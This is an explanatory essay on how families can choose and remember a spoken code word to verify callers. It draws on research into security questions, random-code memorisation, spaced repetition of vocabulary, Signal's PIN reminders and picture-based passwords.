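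*It's no secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009) tested whether acquaintances could guess participants' answers to the secret questions then used by AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, the four most popular webmail providers. Acquaintances whom participants would not have trusted with their passwords guessed 17% of the answers. Partners whom participants did trust guessed 28% of the Hotmail answers, according to *Study*, CIO's news report on the research. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

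These results come from a modest number of people. Memex 1.1's *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?* gives the total as 130, and Science 2.0, quoting New Scientist, reports that the untrusted acquaintances guessed at the answers of 32 webmail users. The pattern is still useful because an impostor who has read a person's social media accounts may know about as much as an acquaintance does.

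Schechter's team also found that 13% of answers could be guessed within five tries by using the most popular answers. Korolkova (2009), in *Secret Questions Are Vulnerable To Guessing Attacks, Study Says*, lists higher rates for some questions: 57% for a favourite sports team, 30% for a favourite town and 25% for the make of a first car. Many participants lived in the same area, which makes the figure for sports teams in particular higher than it would be across a whole country.

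Earlier researchers disagreed about how much acquaintances know. Zviran and Haga (1990) reported in *Cognitive Passwords* that even people close to the participants found the answers difficult to guess. In *Cognitive, Associative, and Conventional Passwords*, Bunnell, Podd and colleagues (1997) tested 86 people and found that those close to them could guess many of the facts. The 2009 result supports Bunnell's finding. In both earlier experiments, people remembered facts better than opinions, which leaves families with an awkward choice because their friends also know the facts.

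Letting users write their own questions doesn't solve the problem. Reeder and Schechter (2011) explain that few people consider everything a good question requires, which is an answer that is memorable, uncommon, impossible to find online and unknown to anyone the user doesn't trust. One of their participants chose "What color are my eyes?" According to CIO, strangers could guess the answers to 15% of self-written questions within five attempts.

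### Pets' names and childhood facts in a family

A family that uses a childhood fact as its secret will probably have little trouble remembering it. Ruth knows the fact as well as Daniel does, so she can accept different wording, and he doesn't have to match an answer he entered on a form years ago. After years without being asked, he is also more likely to remember the dog he grew up with than an invented phrase, because he has other reasons to remember the dog.

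Names make weak secrets because attackers can guess them. *Secret Questions* (Schneier on Security, 2010) quotes research on names from around the world, which found that pets' names are only slightly harder to guess than people's names. An attacker with three guesses at a name would get into at least one account in about 84. The risk to Ruth from any one caller who is guessing is small, but a criminal who calls thousands of families could still succeed with some of them.

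Attackers who look up the answers to secret questions are a greater danger than those who guess. In 2008 an intruder got into the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president, by answering "Wasilla High School" to a question about where she had met her husband. The student accused of the break-in said he had found the answers to her security questions in less than an hour. Palin was famous, but Reeder and Schechter warned in 2011 that social networks also made ordinary people's schools, relatives and preferences easy to look up.

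Programs can do some of this work automatically. Jakobsson and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Griffith and Jakobsson on deriving mothers' maiden names from public records in Texas. That method needed records in a standard form, but AI agents can now search the web and find a dog's name in a birthday caption or a childhood street in a grandmother's obituary, and repeat the search for every name on a list. The guessing rates from 2009 and 2015 don't include such searches, so they probably understate the risk to a family whose personal details are public online.

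Ruth can limit the damage by allowing only one answer. CIO reports that people who gave two popular wrong answers to a question rarely got it right on the third attempt, so extra guesses help an impostor more than a real relative. She should also give no hints. If the caller asks "Was it the spaniel?" and she replies "No, the one before that", she has helped him narrow down the answer.

Ruth and Daniel could also keep the question and agree on a false answer. If their first dog was called Biscuit and they agree to say "Gravel", an impostor who has found the photograph on Instagram will give the wrong name. But Google's users were bad at remembering their false answers, and a frightened Daniel may blurt out the real name. "Gravel" is a code word, so they would have to rehearse it like any other. They should also choose it at random, since people who invent false answers tend to invent the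 same ones.

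## Random codes learned by repeated typing, and how fast they faded

A randomly chosen word avoids the popular choices, but it has no connection to anything the answerer already knows. None of Zviran and Haga's students could recall a random password after three months unless they had written it down. They had only one session to learn it, and Bonneau and Schechter (2014) thought that was the real problem. Computer systems usually give people one short chance to learn a new secret, and people with healthy memories forget unconnected information they encounter only once. *Towards reliable storage of 56-bit secrets in human memory* tested whether people could learn a long random code by typing it repeatedly over several days.

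### Ninety logins

They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for what looked like a study of attention. Participants earned about $20 for logging in to a website 90 times within 15 days. After each login they played a one-minute game, then had to wait half an hour before logging in again. Of the 223 who came back after signing up, 182 had to type a security code after their own password. Nobody told them the study was really about the code, though most came to suspect it.

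The full code was either 12 random letters or six random words from a list of 676 short, common ones, such as "acorn", "fence" and "tulip". Both kinds have the same number of possibilities, about 95 quadrillion (26¹² = 676⁶). Cryptographers call this a 56-bit secret, since it is about as hard to guess as the results of 56 coin tosses. Participants learned the code in three chunks of four letters or two words.

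At the first login, the chunk appeared above the box immediately, and the participant only had to copy it. With each login after that, the delay before it appeared grew by a third of a second. The delay was three seconds the tenth time and reached its maximum of ten seconds the thirty-first time.

People could skip the wait by typing the chunk before it appeared, so anyone in a hurry had a reason to try to remember it. Psychologists call this retrieval practice, which means strengthening a memory by trying to recall it instead of seeing it again. Each correct letter turned green and restarted the countdown, so a person who remembered the beginning had more time to recall the rest. Anyone who remembered nothing waited a few seconds for the chunk to appear and then copied it. The half-hour breaks kept people from holding the chunk in mind from one login to the next. After typing it unaided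 three times in a row, they received the next one.

Of the 133 people who finished the study with a code, 126 typed all of it from memory at some point, typically after about 36 logins. A typical participant spent less than 12 minutes in total on the code. Four of the other seven avoided learning theirs on purpose, waiting for the hint every time because they had worked out that mastering one chunk would bring another. The experiment had no group that learned a code without the delay before the hint, so it can't show how much the delay contributed.

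### Recall after the typing stopped

Bonneau and Schechter waited at least three days after the last login, then asked participants for the code without hints. They asked again at least two weeks later.

| Type of code | About 4 days after training | About 16 days after the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 82% (46 of 56) | 56% (29 of 52) |
| Words | 93% (52 of 56) | 62% (32 of 52) |
| Both | 88% (98 of 112) | 59% (61 of 104) |

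The differences between letters and words are small enough to be due to chance. One participant wrote that "the words are branded into my brain", and most people did remember their codes for a few days.

For a family, the 59% matters more than the 88%, because the people who scored 88% had been typing the code about nine times a day until the week of the test, whereas a family code word is almost never used. Even the 59% overstates how well people would remember an unused code, because the first test gave everyone more retrieval practice. All 13 people who failed the first test and took the second failed again. Of the 91 who had known the code perfectly at the first test, 61 still knew it about 16 days later, and a third had forgotten it.

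The odds of success fell by a factor of five, from 7:1 to about 1.4:1, as the time since last use roughly quadrupled. That is close to the rate for the everyday passwords in Gao's experiment, so ninety repetitions don't seem to have protected the codes from ordinary forgetting.

The wrong answers at the second test show how the codes failed:

| Error | People | Left the missing part blank |
|---|---|---|
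| Right chunks in the wrong order | 5 | – |
| One chunk wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Two chunks wrong | 9 | 4 |
| All three chunks wrong | 18 | 9 |

The proportions are approximate, because the paper lists 52 errors here while its recall figures imply 43, but most people who failed remembered part of the code. They had usually forgotten a whole chunk, and many didn't try to fill the gap. Only three came within two typing errors of the right answer.

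A computer rejects all of these answers, but a human asker can use judgment. Suppose Ruth and Daniel's code is "tulip anvil" and Daniel remembers only that it starts with "tulip". If Ruth accepts one correct word in its proper place, a guesser's chance rises to about 1 in 338, which is still small. Accepting a word that sounds nearly right would help far less often, because people rarely gave one.

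### How random a spoken code must be

A 56-bit code is meant to stop a computer that has a copy of an encrypted file and can test quadrillions of passwords against it. An impostor on the phone gets one or two guesses before Ruth hangs up. If the family draws w words at random from a list of N, and the impostor makes g different guesses, his chance of success is

g / N^w

If the secret is one word from the list of 676, an impostor has a 1 in 676 chance of guessing it in one try and a 1 in 338 chance in two. If the secret is two words, the chance in one try is 1 in 456,976. These figures assume that the impostor has the list, so the family doesn't need to hide it.

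For a randomly chosen word, retention is a much bigger problem than length. With one random word, impostors who guess would get through in one or two of every thousand calls, while relatives as forgetful as the participants at the second test would fail in about 400 of every thousand. A second word can prevent only the one or two false acceptances, and it gives Daniel more to forget.

A correct answer would also be strong evidence that the caller is Daniel. Even if he had only an even chance of remembering his one word, he would be 338 times as likely as a guesser to give it. For the best pair of Google's secret questions, that ratio was 59 to 1. Two words are better against a criminal who automates his calls. If 10,000 families each used a single word, one guess at each would get past about 15 of them. Neither length helps if the impostor has read the code in the family's group chat.

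A code word is easier to guess if the family picks one it likes. *Learning Assigned Secrets for Unlocking Mobile Devices* (Schechter and Bonneau, 2015) estimates that three guesses would find as many as 9.23% of the four-digit PINs people choose for themselves, compared with 0.03% of random ones. People favour birthdays and sequences like 1234. To avoid this problem, a family can number a list of words, let a random number generator pick one, and keep the first result. Drawing again until a nice word comes up would bring the family's tastes back into the choice.

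### Assigned against chosen secrets

Armies have long assigned soldiers spoken passwords. Roman soldiers learned a new watchword every night, and Allied troops on D-Day used "flash", "thunder" and "welcome". When passwords change daily, soldiers have to remember each one for only a day, but relatives who rarely see each other can't change theirs that often.

It isn't clear that people forget an assigned secret sooner than one they chose. Bonneau and Schechter reviewed several direct comparisons and found none that showed assigned passwords to be harder to remember. However, written copies distort two of the comparisons, which weakens this evidence. One is Zviran and Haga's, and in the other the researchers had encouraged people to keep a copy until they knew the password.

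In *Understanding Password Preferences, Memorability, and Security through a Human-Centered Lens* (Paker, Ozdel and Kasneci, 2026), 15 people invented passwords for eight imaginary websites and, for each site, kept either their own or one of four machine-made alternatives. Five minutes later, they tried to pick out the password they had kept from five options. They were right for 95% of their own passwords and 54% of the machine-made ones, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. However, the machine-made passwords were altered versions of the person's own, which made the options easy to confuse, whereas Daniel is less likely to confuse "tulip" with another word he knows.

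Practice seems to remove most of the difference, at least for a few days. Schechter and Bonneau assigned some people a random four-digit PIN and let others choose one, then had them log in about 50 times over up to eight days. Three days after the last login, none of the 110 people tested on an assigned PIN or the 76 tested on a chosen one had forgotten it. But 45% of those who had to memorise an assigned PIN at the start had written it down or stored it. When the website taught the PIN gradually, with the growing delay, only 10% did so, and nobody forgot it. A family that draws a random word should therefore expect to put in more effort at the start.

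### Stories that tie the words together

Repetition alone doesn't give a random word any meaning, but a mnemonic, or memory aid, connects it to something else. *Testing Computer-Aided Mnemonics and Feedback for Fast Memorization of High-Value Secrets* (Das, Hong and Schechter, 2016) compared several ways of learning six random words over 45 logins. One group only typed the words, as in the earlier experiment. Another wrote two sentences, each containing three of the words in order, and spent ten seconds picturing each sentence. Their example, for "cat", "leaf" and "wind", was a pink cat chasing a giant leaf. At later logins the website first showed each sentence with gaps for the secret words, then only black bars, and finally nothing, so that people came to rely on memory.

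The story group typically learned the words in 7.5 sessions, compared with 12 for the group that only typed. After two weeks without use, 75% of the story group and 60% of the typing group recalled all six words in order, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting answers with one swap of neighbouring words as correct raises the figures to 84% and 65%, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

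More elaborate help did not work better. A third group wrote a separate sentence linking each word to a rhyme such as "one is nun". They had to remember six sentences as well as six words, and only 42% recalled everything.

A written sentence can also help someone recall a forgotten code. Thirteen people in the story group failed the two-week test and then saw their own sentences with the secret words removed. Six then gave the whole code correctly, and six more came close. But a sentence about a pink animal chasing something that blows in the wind also helps an impostor guess the code, so Ruth shouldn't read it out to a caller.

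Blocki, Komanduri and colleagues (2015), in *Spaced Repetition and Mnemonics Enable Recall of Multiple Strong Passwords*, used hints that don't reveal the secret. Each participant saw a photograph of a scene and chose a famous person. A computer then picked an action and an object at random, regardless of the scene and person. One participant might have to imagine Darth Vader bribing a roach on a lily pad. At each test, the participant saw Darth Vader and the lily pad and had to supply "bribing" and "roach". Because the secret words were chosen independently of the hint, it helps only someone who has learned the story. An impostor would be about as likely to guess the pair as a four-digit PIN.

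The tests came at growing intervals. In one schedule, people took three tests within the first day or so and then waited two days, four, eight and so on, up to a final gap of 64 days. Anyone who failed saw the answer and learned it again. These are the shares of returning participants who had passed every test so far:

| Stories to remember | By day 64 | By day 128 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% (44 of 44) | 100% (43 of 43) |
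| Two | 100% (33 of 33) | 90% (27 of 30) |
| Four | 79% (27 of 34) | 55% (17 of 31) |

People with four stories did significantly worse than people with one, even when Blocki and colleagues counted only failures on the first story. So having more chances to fail doesn't explain the whole difference. The stories also interfered with each other in memory, which is another reason for a family to have one code word and keep it.

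Intervals that grew more slowly gave better results. Another group learned four stories and took ten tests, the first after 12 hours and the last after a gap of 56 days. On day 158, 82% of those who returned had never failed. Much of the forgetting happened before the first test, so Ruth should test Daniel on a new word the next morning.

The stories may matter less in the long run than the repeated tests. On the doubling schedule, 79% of people with four stories passed every test through day 64, compared with 56% of those who learned the same kind of words without pictures. Through day 128, the figures were 55% and 50%, too close to tell apart.

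### From the keyboard to the telephone

The participants were paid volunteers typing at a keyboard, and their ages limit how well the results apply to families on the phone. The median age in the first experiment was 29, and only three of the 170 people who finished were over 60. Das and colleagues found that older participants needed more sessions to learn their words.

Typing a code may also leave a different kind of memory from saying it. Schechter and Bonneau taught some people a random sequence of keys by rearranging the digits on an on-screen keypad, and 80% of them remembered it purely as a pattern of positions. To give it over the phone, they would have had to picture the keypad and work out what to say. People who learned words would probably find this easier, but none of the experiments tested whether people could say their codes aloud or recall them when frightened.

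Participants also kept practicing the code because they had to log in to earn their money. Ruth and Daniel have no such routine, but when Daniel visits, Ruth could copy the method by asking him for the word, waiting while he tries to remember it, and telling him only if he gives up.

In other ways the volunteers' task was harder than a family's. They had to reproduce six words or 12 letters exactly, while Daniel may need only one word. The error counts suggest that people in the word group still knew about four in five of their two-word chunks at the second test, although only 62% knew all three chunks. The perfect scores for a single story are more encouraging, but those people had taken nine tests by then, had a picture to remind them, and could look through a list of possible answers.

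The objection weakens the good results more than the bad ones. Being young, drilled and calm should have helped the volunteers remember, so it can't explain why a third of the people who knew their code forgot it in about two weeks. A family that agrees on a word once and never practises it has only one reason to expect better, which is that its secret is shorter. The good results also don't show that people can remember a code for years, because the longest planned gap between tests in any of these experiments was 64 days.

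## Vocabulary kept for years, and Signal's PIN reminders

People who learn a foreign language at school may go years without using it, as a family may with a code word. Psychologists have followed such learners for far longer than anyone has followed users of random codes. They have also varied the timing of practice, so their results can help estimate how often Ruth should quiz Daniel about "heron".

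### Three hundred word pairs and four learners

*Maintenance of Foreign Language Vocabulary and the Spacing Effect* (Bahrick et al., 1993) describes a nine-year study in which its four authors, the psychologist Harry Bahrick and three members of his family, learned 300 pairs of English and foreign words. They practised some of the words in 13 sessions and others in 26, with 14, 28 or 56 days between sessions. In each session they practised until they reached a fixed standard. They then stopped practising and tested themselves one, two, three and five years later. The study took nine years because the slowest schedule, 26 sessions 56 days apart, lasted nearly four years and the last test came five years after that.

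Wider spacing made up for less practice. Thirteen sessions 56 days apart led to about the same retention as 26 sessions 14 days apart. According to *Allocating Student Study Time*, a 2002 American Educator column by the psychologist Daniel Willingham, at every test from one year to five, the learners remembered most from the 56-day schedule, less from the 28-day schedule and least from the 14-day schedule.

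The wide schedule needed fewer sessions but took longer. Thirteen sessions 56 days apart take 672 days, while 26 sessions 14 days apart take 350. A student preparing for a distant exam may not mind, but Ruth could get the alarming call in the first month, so she can't wait 56 days before first asking Daniel for the word.

The study also makes wide spacing look slightly better than it is, because the learners forgot more during the longer gaps and so needed more practice in each session to get back to the standard. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) point out in *Spacing Effects in Learning* that this makes it hard to separate the effect of spacing from the effect of extra practice.

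Willingham gives percentages for an earlier experiment, in which Bahrick and Elizabeth Phelps taught people 50 Spanish words and tested them eight years later. Everyone had seven or eight sessions, and in each one they practised until they could produce the whole list without a mistake:

| Time between sessions | Recalled after eight years | Correct on a multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | 6% | 71% |
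| One day | 8% | 80% |
| 30 days | 15% | 83% |

Monthly sessions more than doubled recall compared with sessions a few minutes apart, but people who had them still couldn't recall 85% of the words after eight years without practice. Spacing out the initial sessions evidently isn't enough to make a word last that long. The multiple-choice scores are much higher, partly because of guessing, but Daniel will have to recall the word without seeing it.

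### School Spanish after fifty years

Some knowledge lasts for decades without practice. Bahrick (1984), in *Semantic memory content in permastore*, tested 733 people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. Their knowledge declined for the first three to six years, then stayed level for as long as 30 years before declining again. Most had used their Spanish so little since school that Bahrick could detect no effect of rehearsal. How much they remembered depended mainly on how much they had originally learned. Those who had taken several courses and earned high grades still scored 80% on some tests after 50 years.

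Bahrick called this lasting state "permastore". He estimated that each piece of knowledge had either disappeared within six years or survived for more than 25. If the same is true of code words, a family that practised its word for six years could perhaps stop. The first three years would still be the hardest, because they fall in the period when people forget most.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser explained the Spanish results differently, arguing that people remember the general structure of a subject and use it to reconstruct the details. Someone who remembers how Spanish works can often piece together a half-forgotten word, but Daniel knows nothing that would help him reconstruct "heron". Street names also have almost no structure, and Bahrick himself had found that people quickly forgot those of a city where they had lived briefly.

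Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested Neisser's idea on 373 former students of a cognitive psychology course, who had taken the final exam between three months and more than ten years earlier. Memory for names and concepts declined for about three years and then levelled off, and the names of researchers faded faster than the concepts. This supports Neisser's idea, and it suggests that a family's code word would also fade faster than a concept, since a code word is more like a name.

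At the longer intervals, the former students didn't realise that they had remembered the material accurately. Zviran and Haga's students had made the opposite mistake with their passwords, so Ruth has to ask for the word itself, as she would learn little by asking "You remember our word, don't you?"

### How long to wait before a review

The most systematic evidence on timing comes from the experiment by Cepeda and colleagues, in which 1,354 people learned 32 obscure facts online. One was that Norway eats the most spicy Mexican food of any European nation. The answer to each question was a single word of five or six letters, similar to a verification word such as "heron".

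Participants first practised until they had answered each question correctly once. They had one review 0 to 105 days later, in which they answered each question twice and saw the correct answer each time. The final test came 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after the review. Each participant had one of 26 combinations of these two delays.

| Days from review to final test | Best gap before the review | Gain in recall over no gap | Recall with the best gap |
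|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 days | 10% | 89% |
| 35 | 8 days | 59% | 67% |
| 70 | 12 days | 111% | 52% |
| 350 | 27 days | 77% | 19% |

The best gaps are estimates from curves drawn through the results, and the gains are for the best gap among those the researchers tried. The last column comes from a formula that they fitted to the data. With g for the gap and t for the time from the review to the final test, both in days, it is

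recall = a × (0.011t + 1)^−r

where

a = 0.76 + 0.24e^(−0.017g)

r = 1 + 0.092 × (ln(g + 1) − 3.453)²

Here a is recall immediately after the review, and r is the rate of forgetting after that. A longer gap lowers a, because people have forgotten more by the time they review. But it also lowers r, up to a point, so what they relearn lasts longer. The best gap balances these two effects, and it gets longer as the final test moves further away.

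If the formula still held after three years, people who reviewed the facts once, at the best time, would recall only about 7% of them, so one well-timed quiz would not be enough for Ruth and Daniel.

The formula is less useful for choosing the gap. The rate r is lowest when the gap is about 31 days, and a only falls as the gap grows, so the formula never gives a best gap longer than about 31 days, however long the memory has to last. Yet Cepeda and colleagues advise people who want to remember something for several years to wait at least several months before reviewing it. The best gaps in the table grow roughly with the square root of the retention interval, and extending that trend to three years gives about 50 days, which is between the two.

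The data end at 350 days, so they can't show which of these estimates is right. A family should probably favour the longer ones, because recall in the experiment rose steeply as the gap approached its best length and fell only gradually beyond it.

All these figures assume one review, but a family can have several. Researchers disagree about whether growing or equal gaps between reviews lead to better recall on a final test, and the difference is usually small. Growing gaps do help people remember more of the material before that test. They should therefore suit a family better, because it has no final test date and needs to remember the word whenever the call comes.

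Heavy practice on the first day is a poor substitute for later reviews. In *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention*, Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues (2005) had 218 students learn geography facts or word definitions, and had some continue well past a perfect score. The extra study helped a lot after one week, but most of the advantage disappeared over the following weeks.

### Why Ruth should ask for the word

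Ruth could remind Daniel of the word or ask him for it. Karpicke and Roediger (2008) compared these two kinds of practice in *The Critical Importance of Retrieval for Learning*. They had 40 undergraduates learn 40 Swahili words with their English meanings, such as "mashua" for boat, by alternately studying the list and taking tests on it. Once a student had recalled a pair correctly, what happened to that pair next depended on the student's group. All the students took a final test a week later.

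| After the first correct answer | Recalled a week later |
|---|---|
| Kept studying the pair and kept taking tests on it | About 80% |
| Took more tests on it without studying it | About 80% |
| Studied it more without taking tests on it | 36% |
| Dropped it altogether | 33% |

The amount of practice doesn't explain the difference. Students who only took more tests averaged 237 trials, and those who only studied more averaged 243. Even the worst student who kept taking tests on every pair (63%) scored higher than the best student who didn't (60%). All the groups had predicted that they would remember about half the words.

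In *The Critical Importance of Retrieval—and Spacing—for Learning*, Soderstrom, Kerr and Bjork (2016) repeated the experiment with 64 students and got the same pattern, but they qualified the result by noting that the groups also differed in spacing. Students who kept taking tests on all 40 pairs had long gaps between their study periods. For students who dropped pairs from the tests, the gaps shrank as they learned.

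Soderstrom's team therefore ran a second experiment, in which each of 36 students learned ten pairs under each of the four treatments, mixed together. The spacing was now the same for every pair, and extra study clearly helped. Students remembered pairs slightly better after extra tests alone than after extra study alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. So hearing "heron" again would probably help Daniel remember it, at least if enough time had passed since he last heard it.

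Asking Daniel for the word is still better than reminding him of it, because his answer also shows Ruth whether he knows it. If she says "Don't forget, it's heron", he will nod whether or not he had forgotten. A typed reminder could also leak. Asking also lets him practise recalling the word when he hears the question, as he will have to do in an emergency.

If he can't remember it, she should tell him the answer at once. Trying to remember something strengthens the memory mainly when the attempt succeeds, so a failed attempt with no correction doesn't help him remember it, as with the people who failed both tests of Bonneau and Schechter's random codes. In Cepeda's experiment, by contrast, the correct answer appeared after every attempt in the review.

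A correction also keeps a person from learning the wrong answer. If Daniel says "kingfisher" and Ruth changes the subject, he may leave believing he was right, and say it with more confidence next time. She should let him think for a while, tell him the word if he gives up, have him say it, and ask again before he goes home.

### How Signal asks for a PIN

Signal, an encrypted messaging app, applies the same principles to a secret that people need about as rarely as a code word. *Introducing Signal PINs* (Signal, 2020) announced a code of at least four digits, which can be longer and include letters. The PIN lets users recover their profile, settings and contacts when they lose or replace a phone. Users can also turn on a registration lock, which stops anyone who has hijacked their phone number from opening a Signal account with it without the PIN. Nobody needs the PIN to send messages, so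 a user could easily go from one phone to the next without typing it.

Signal doesn't know users' PINs and can't recover forgotten ones, so the app periodically asks users to enter theirs. 9to5Mac (2020) listed the intervals at launch as 12 hours, one day, three days, seven days and then every 14 days. As of June 2026, Signal's help page no longer gives fixed intervals. According to the page, reminders become less frequent if users consistently enter the PIN correctly, and more frequent if they need several attempts. Users must enter their PIN to turn the reminders off.

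A reminder every two weeks is much more frequent than the vocabulary studies suggest is necessary. Someone who kept a phone for three years on the original schedule would enter the PIN about 80 times, while Bahrick's family did well with 13 sessions per word. An app can easily send extra reminders, but a family has to find an occasion for each one.

The reminders also reveal a forgotten PIN while it is still easy to replace. A user who can't remember the PIN but still has access to the app can choose a new one. A user who first discovers the problem on a new phone loses the saved settings and, if the registration lock is on, may have to wait up to seven days to get back in. Similarly, Ruth and Daniel can fix the problem in a minute if he forgets the word at the kitchen table, but not if he forgets it in a hospital corridor.

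The seven-day wait is a sensible fallback because it hinders a thief more than it hinders the owner. The lock expires only after seven days without activity, and the countdown restarts whenever the owner's app connects to Signal. So a hijacker who doesn't know the PIN can't wait for the lock to expire while the owner is still using the app.

### What users made of the reminders

Bailey, Markert and Aviv (2021), in *I have no idea what they're trying to accomplish*, surveyed 235 Signal users, most of them young men and nearly two-thirds with a technical background. Only 56% could explain what the PIN was for. The paper's title quotes one of the others, who reasoned that a request that appeared every few weeks and could be dismissed was no way to check anyone's identity. That was correct, because the request was only practice in remembering the PIN, but the app hadn't made this clear. So Ruth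 should tell Daniel why she is asking, or he may treat the question as a joke and stop answering.

Of the 191 people who still used a PIN, 89% said they rarely or never had trouble remembering it. Most of those who knew about the reminders entered the PIN at least occasionally when prompted. But 45 people had turned the reminders off, about half of them because they kept the PIN in a password manager. Another 11 found the reminders annoying, and 10 thought they didn't need them or already knew the PIN by heart.

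Bailey and colleagues relied on what people told them and never tested anyone's memory, so the 89% doesn't prove that the reminders work. Many participants could look up the PIN, and others practiced it elsewhere because they used the same one for a bank card or to unlock their phone. The survey also had no comparison group without reminders. The survey does show that most people will put up with occasional quizzes, at least from an app.

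Sixty of the 191 didn't know what they would do if they forgot the PIN. A family that practises its word may overlook this too, so it should agree in advance on what to do if somebody can't remember it.

WhatsApp has a similar six-digit PIN for its two-step verification, which protects an account when someone registers the phone number again. Its app also asks for the PIN from time to time to help users remember it. Unlike Signal, WhatsApp lets users add an email address for resetting a forgotten PIN. This makes forgetting the PIN less of a problem, but anyone who gets into the email account can reset the PIN too.

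The U.S. Army Special Operations Command recommends keeping Signal's PIN reminders on, but also changing the PIN periodically. Those changes can undermine the reminders, and they have the same drawbacks as the routine changes of phrase that Starling Bank suggests.

### A rehearsal schedule for three years

The evidence supports frequent practice at first and longer gaps later. No experiment has tested the following schedule as a whole, but several of its steps are close to ones that researchers have measured:

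| Day | Gap since last use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Measured: Cepeda and colleagues had people recall each answer once before they stopped |
| 1 | 1 day | Measured: much of the forgetting in the picture-story experiment by Blocki and colleagues came before the first test |
| 7 | 6 days | Measured: within the range of gaps in the same experiment |
| 30 | 23 days | Measured: near the best gap for remembering a fact for about a year after a single review |
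| 90 | 60 days | Measured: close to the 56-day gap that worked best for Bahrick and colleagues |
| 180 | 90 days | Partly measured: people have gone this long before a single review, but not as one step in a series |
| 365 | 185 days | Mostly extrapolated |
| 545, 730, 910 and 1,095 | About 180 days | Extrapolated |

The six-month gap has a little support. In a laboratory study that Cepeda's team ran before the online one, 150 people reviewed facts and the names of obscure objects after gaps of up to six months, then took a final test six months after the review. A one-month gap worked best, and longer gaps were only slightly worse, while shorter ones were much worse. But participants again reviewed the material only once, and nobody has checked whether people still remember a word after three years if they rehearse it twice a year.

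Rehearsing every six months is more trouble than rehearsing yearly, but it shortens the time a forgotten word can go unnoticed. If Daniel remembers "heron" in June and has forgotten it by December, the family has been unprotected for at most six months, whereas with yearly rehearsals it could have been up to a year.

The activation formula that Gao and colleagues used for passwords gives a rough idea of how much the later rehearsals help. With the values from the earlier example, the sum just before the last rehearsal, on day 1,095, is 0.39. If the family had stopped rehearsing after the first year, it would be 0.22. The three rehearsals in between therefore make the odds of recall about four times as high. This is probably an underestimate, because the formula leaves out the benefit of spacing.

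The exact days don't matter much. After the first year, the family could rehearse at Christmas and again on a summer visit, which is easier to remember than day 545. If Daniel can't recall the word, Ruth should restart the schedule and ask again the next day, a week later and a month later. Signal similarly reminds users more often after several wrong attempts. If neither of them can remember the word, they need a new one.

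Ruth has to practise too, because she can't judge Daniel's answer if she has forgotten the word. She should recall it silently before she asks. They should also swap roles now and then, since she might one day be the person calling from a hospital.

A criminal can exploit the rehearsal. Someone with a clone of Ruth's voice could phone Daniel, say "Let's practise our word", and use his answer on the real Ruth an hour later. Scammers who pose as Signal staff use the same trick, and Signal warns users that its real staff will never ask them to verify a PIN in a chat. The safest rule for a family is to rehearse only face to face. Relatives who live too far apart for that can rehearse by phone if the person who has to say the word makes the call, to a number they already have.

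### One word instead of a list

This schedule rests partly on a handful of learners and on long lists of vocabulary, whereas Ruth and Daniel have one secret word. The nine-year study had only four learners, all from one family, who designed the experiment and so knew which schedules they expected to work best. Cepeda's experiment had far more people, but only 25 to 45 in each of the groups that took the final test after 350 days, and it counted only those who completed all three sessions. The general benefit of spacing isn't in doubt, but the best gap for a memory that must last three years is much less certain.

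The use of lists is less of a problem, and may even make the results too pessimistic. A person who learns 300 word pairs can confuse any one of them with the other 299, while a family has only one code word. People in the experiment by Blocki and colleagues did better with one story than with four. A family can also choose from a list of easy words. Bahrick and colleagues found that spacing helped with both hard and easy words, so it should help Daniel whether "heron" is hard or easy for him.

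In other respects, the code word is harder to remember. A vocabulary test gives a distinctive cue for each answer, such as "mashua" for "boat", but the question "What's our word?" is not a distinctive cue. Language students also come across words they know in songs and on menus. Seeing a heron gives Daniel practice at answering his mother only if it reminds him of the code word. None of these experiments asked frightened people to recall a word.

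Ruth can't tell from the average on other people's vocabulary tests whether her own son will remember, but she can find out by rehearsing with him. If Daniel produces "heron" without help after six months of not using it, she knows that he can go about that long, and the family might try a slightly longer gap. If he fails, six months was too long for him, and they should rehearse the word sooner next time.

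## Secret pictures: remembered for months, and hardly missed when absent

After eight years without practice, people in Bahrick and Phelps's experiment recalled few of their Spanish words but recognised most of them on a multiple-choice test. Some designers of login systems have tried to exploit this difference by asking people to recognise secret pictures rather than recall secret words. Banks have also used pictures to prove to customers that a website was genuine. Experiments with the banks' pictures tested whether people notice when a check is missing, which bears on whether Ruth would ask Daniel for the code word at all.

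### Faces after five months

In Passfaces, a commercial login system, each user's secret is a set of photographs of faces, and users log in by picking those faces out of larger sets. According to *Facelock*, a paper on logging in with familiar faces, a 1998 evaluation by Valentine found that 72% of participants remembered their faces at the first attempt after five months. Zviran and Haga's students recalled only 27% of their invented passwords after three months. The odds of success were about seven times as high with faces, despite the longer delay.

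Lucky guesses can't explain much of the 72% on a recognition test. If a user has to pick one face out of nine, four times in a row, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 6,561 chance of getting all four right. A better reason for caution is that Zviran and Haga's students were learning several kinds of secret at once, which probably made their passwords harder to remember.

### Pictures learned without effort

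People can also learn from pictures without trying to memorise them. Someone who has seen a clear drawing of a mushroom will tend to recognise it more easily weeks later from a version with most of its lines missing. This effect, called priming, is a form of implicit memory, which influences what people do without any deliberate effort to remember, as when they ride a bicycle. In a study by Mitchell, priming lasted 17 years, even in people who did not remember taking part in the original experiment.

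Denning, Bowers and colleagues (2011), in *Exploring Implicit Memory for Painless Password Recovery*, tried to use priming to identify people who had forgotten a password. They recruited 103 people at RSA, a security company, and asked each to name the objects in 75 line drawings, chosen at random from a collection of 150. In later tests, participants tried to name fragments of drawings, only some of which they had seen complete. An average of 27 days after the original task, 77 people took the first test and 69 took the second.

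They named 45.8% of the drawings they had seen before and 38.8% of the others, a small but real difference. In the proposed login, users would score a point for each familiar drawing they named and for each unfamiliar one they failed to name. An impostor who was good at recognising fragments would gain nothing by naming them all, because he wouldn't know which half the real user had seen.

Denning and colleagues calculated how many drawings a login would need if it was to turn away no more than 2.5% of real users and let in no more than 0.5% of impostors. If α is the difference between the two naming rates, the number of drawings is about

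(5.8/α)²

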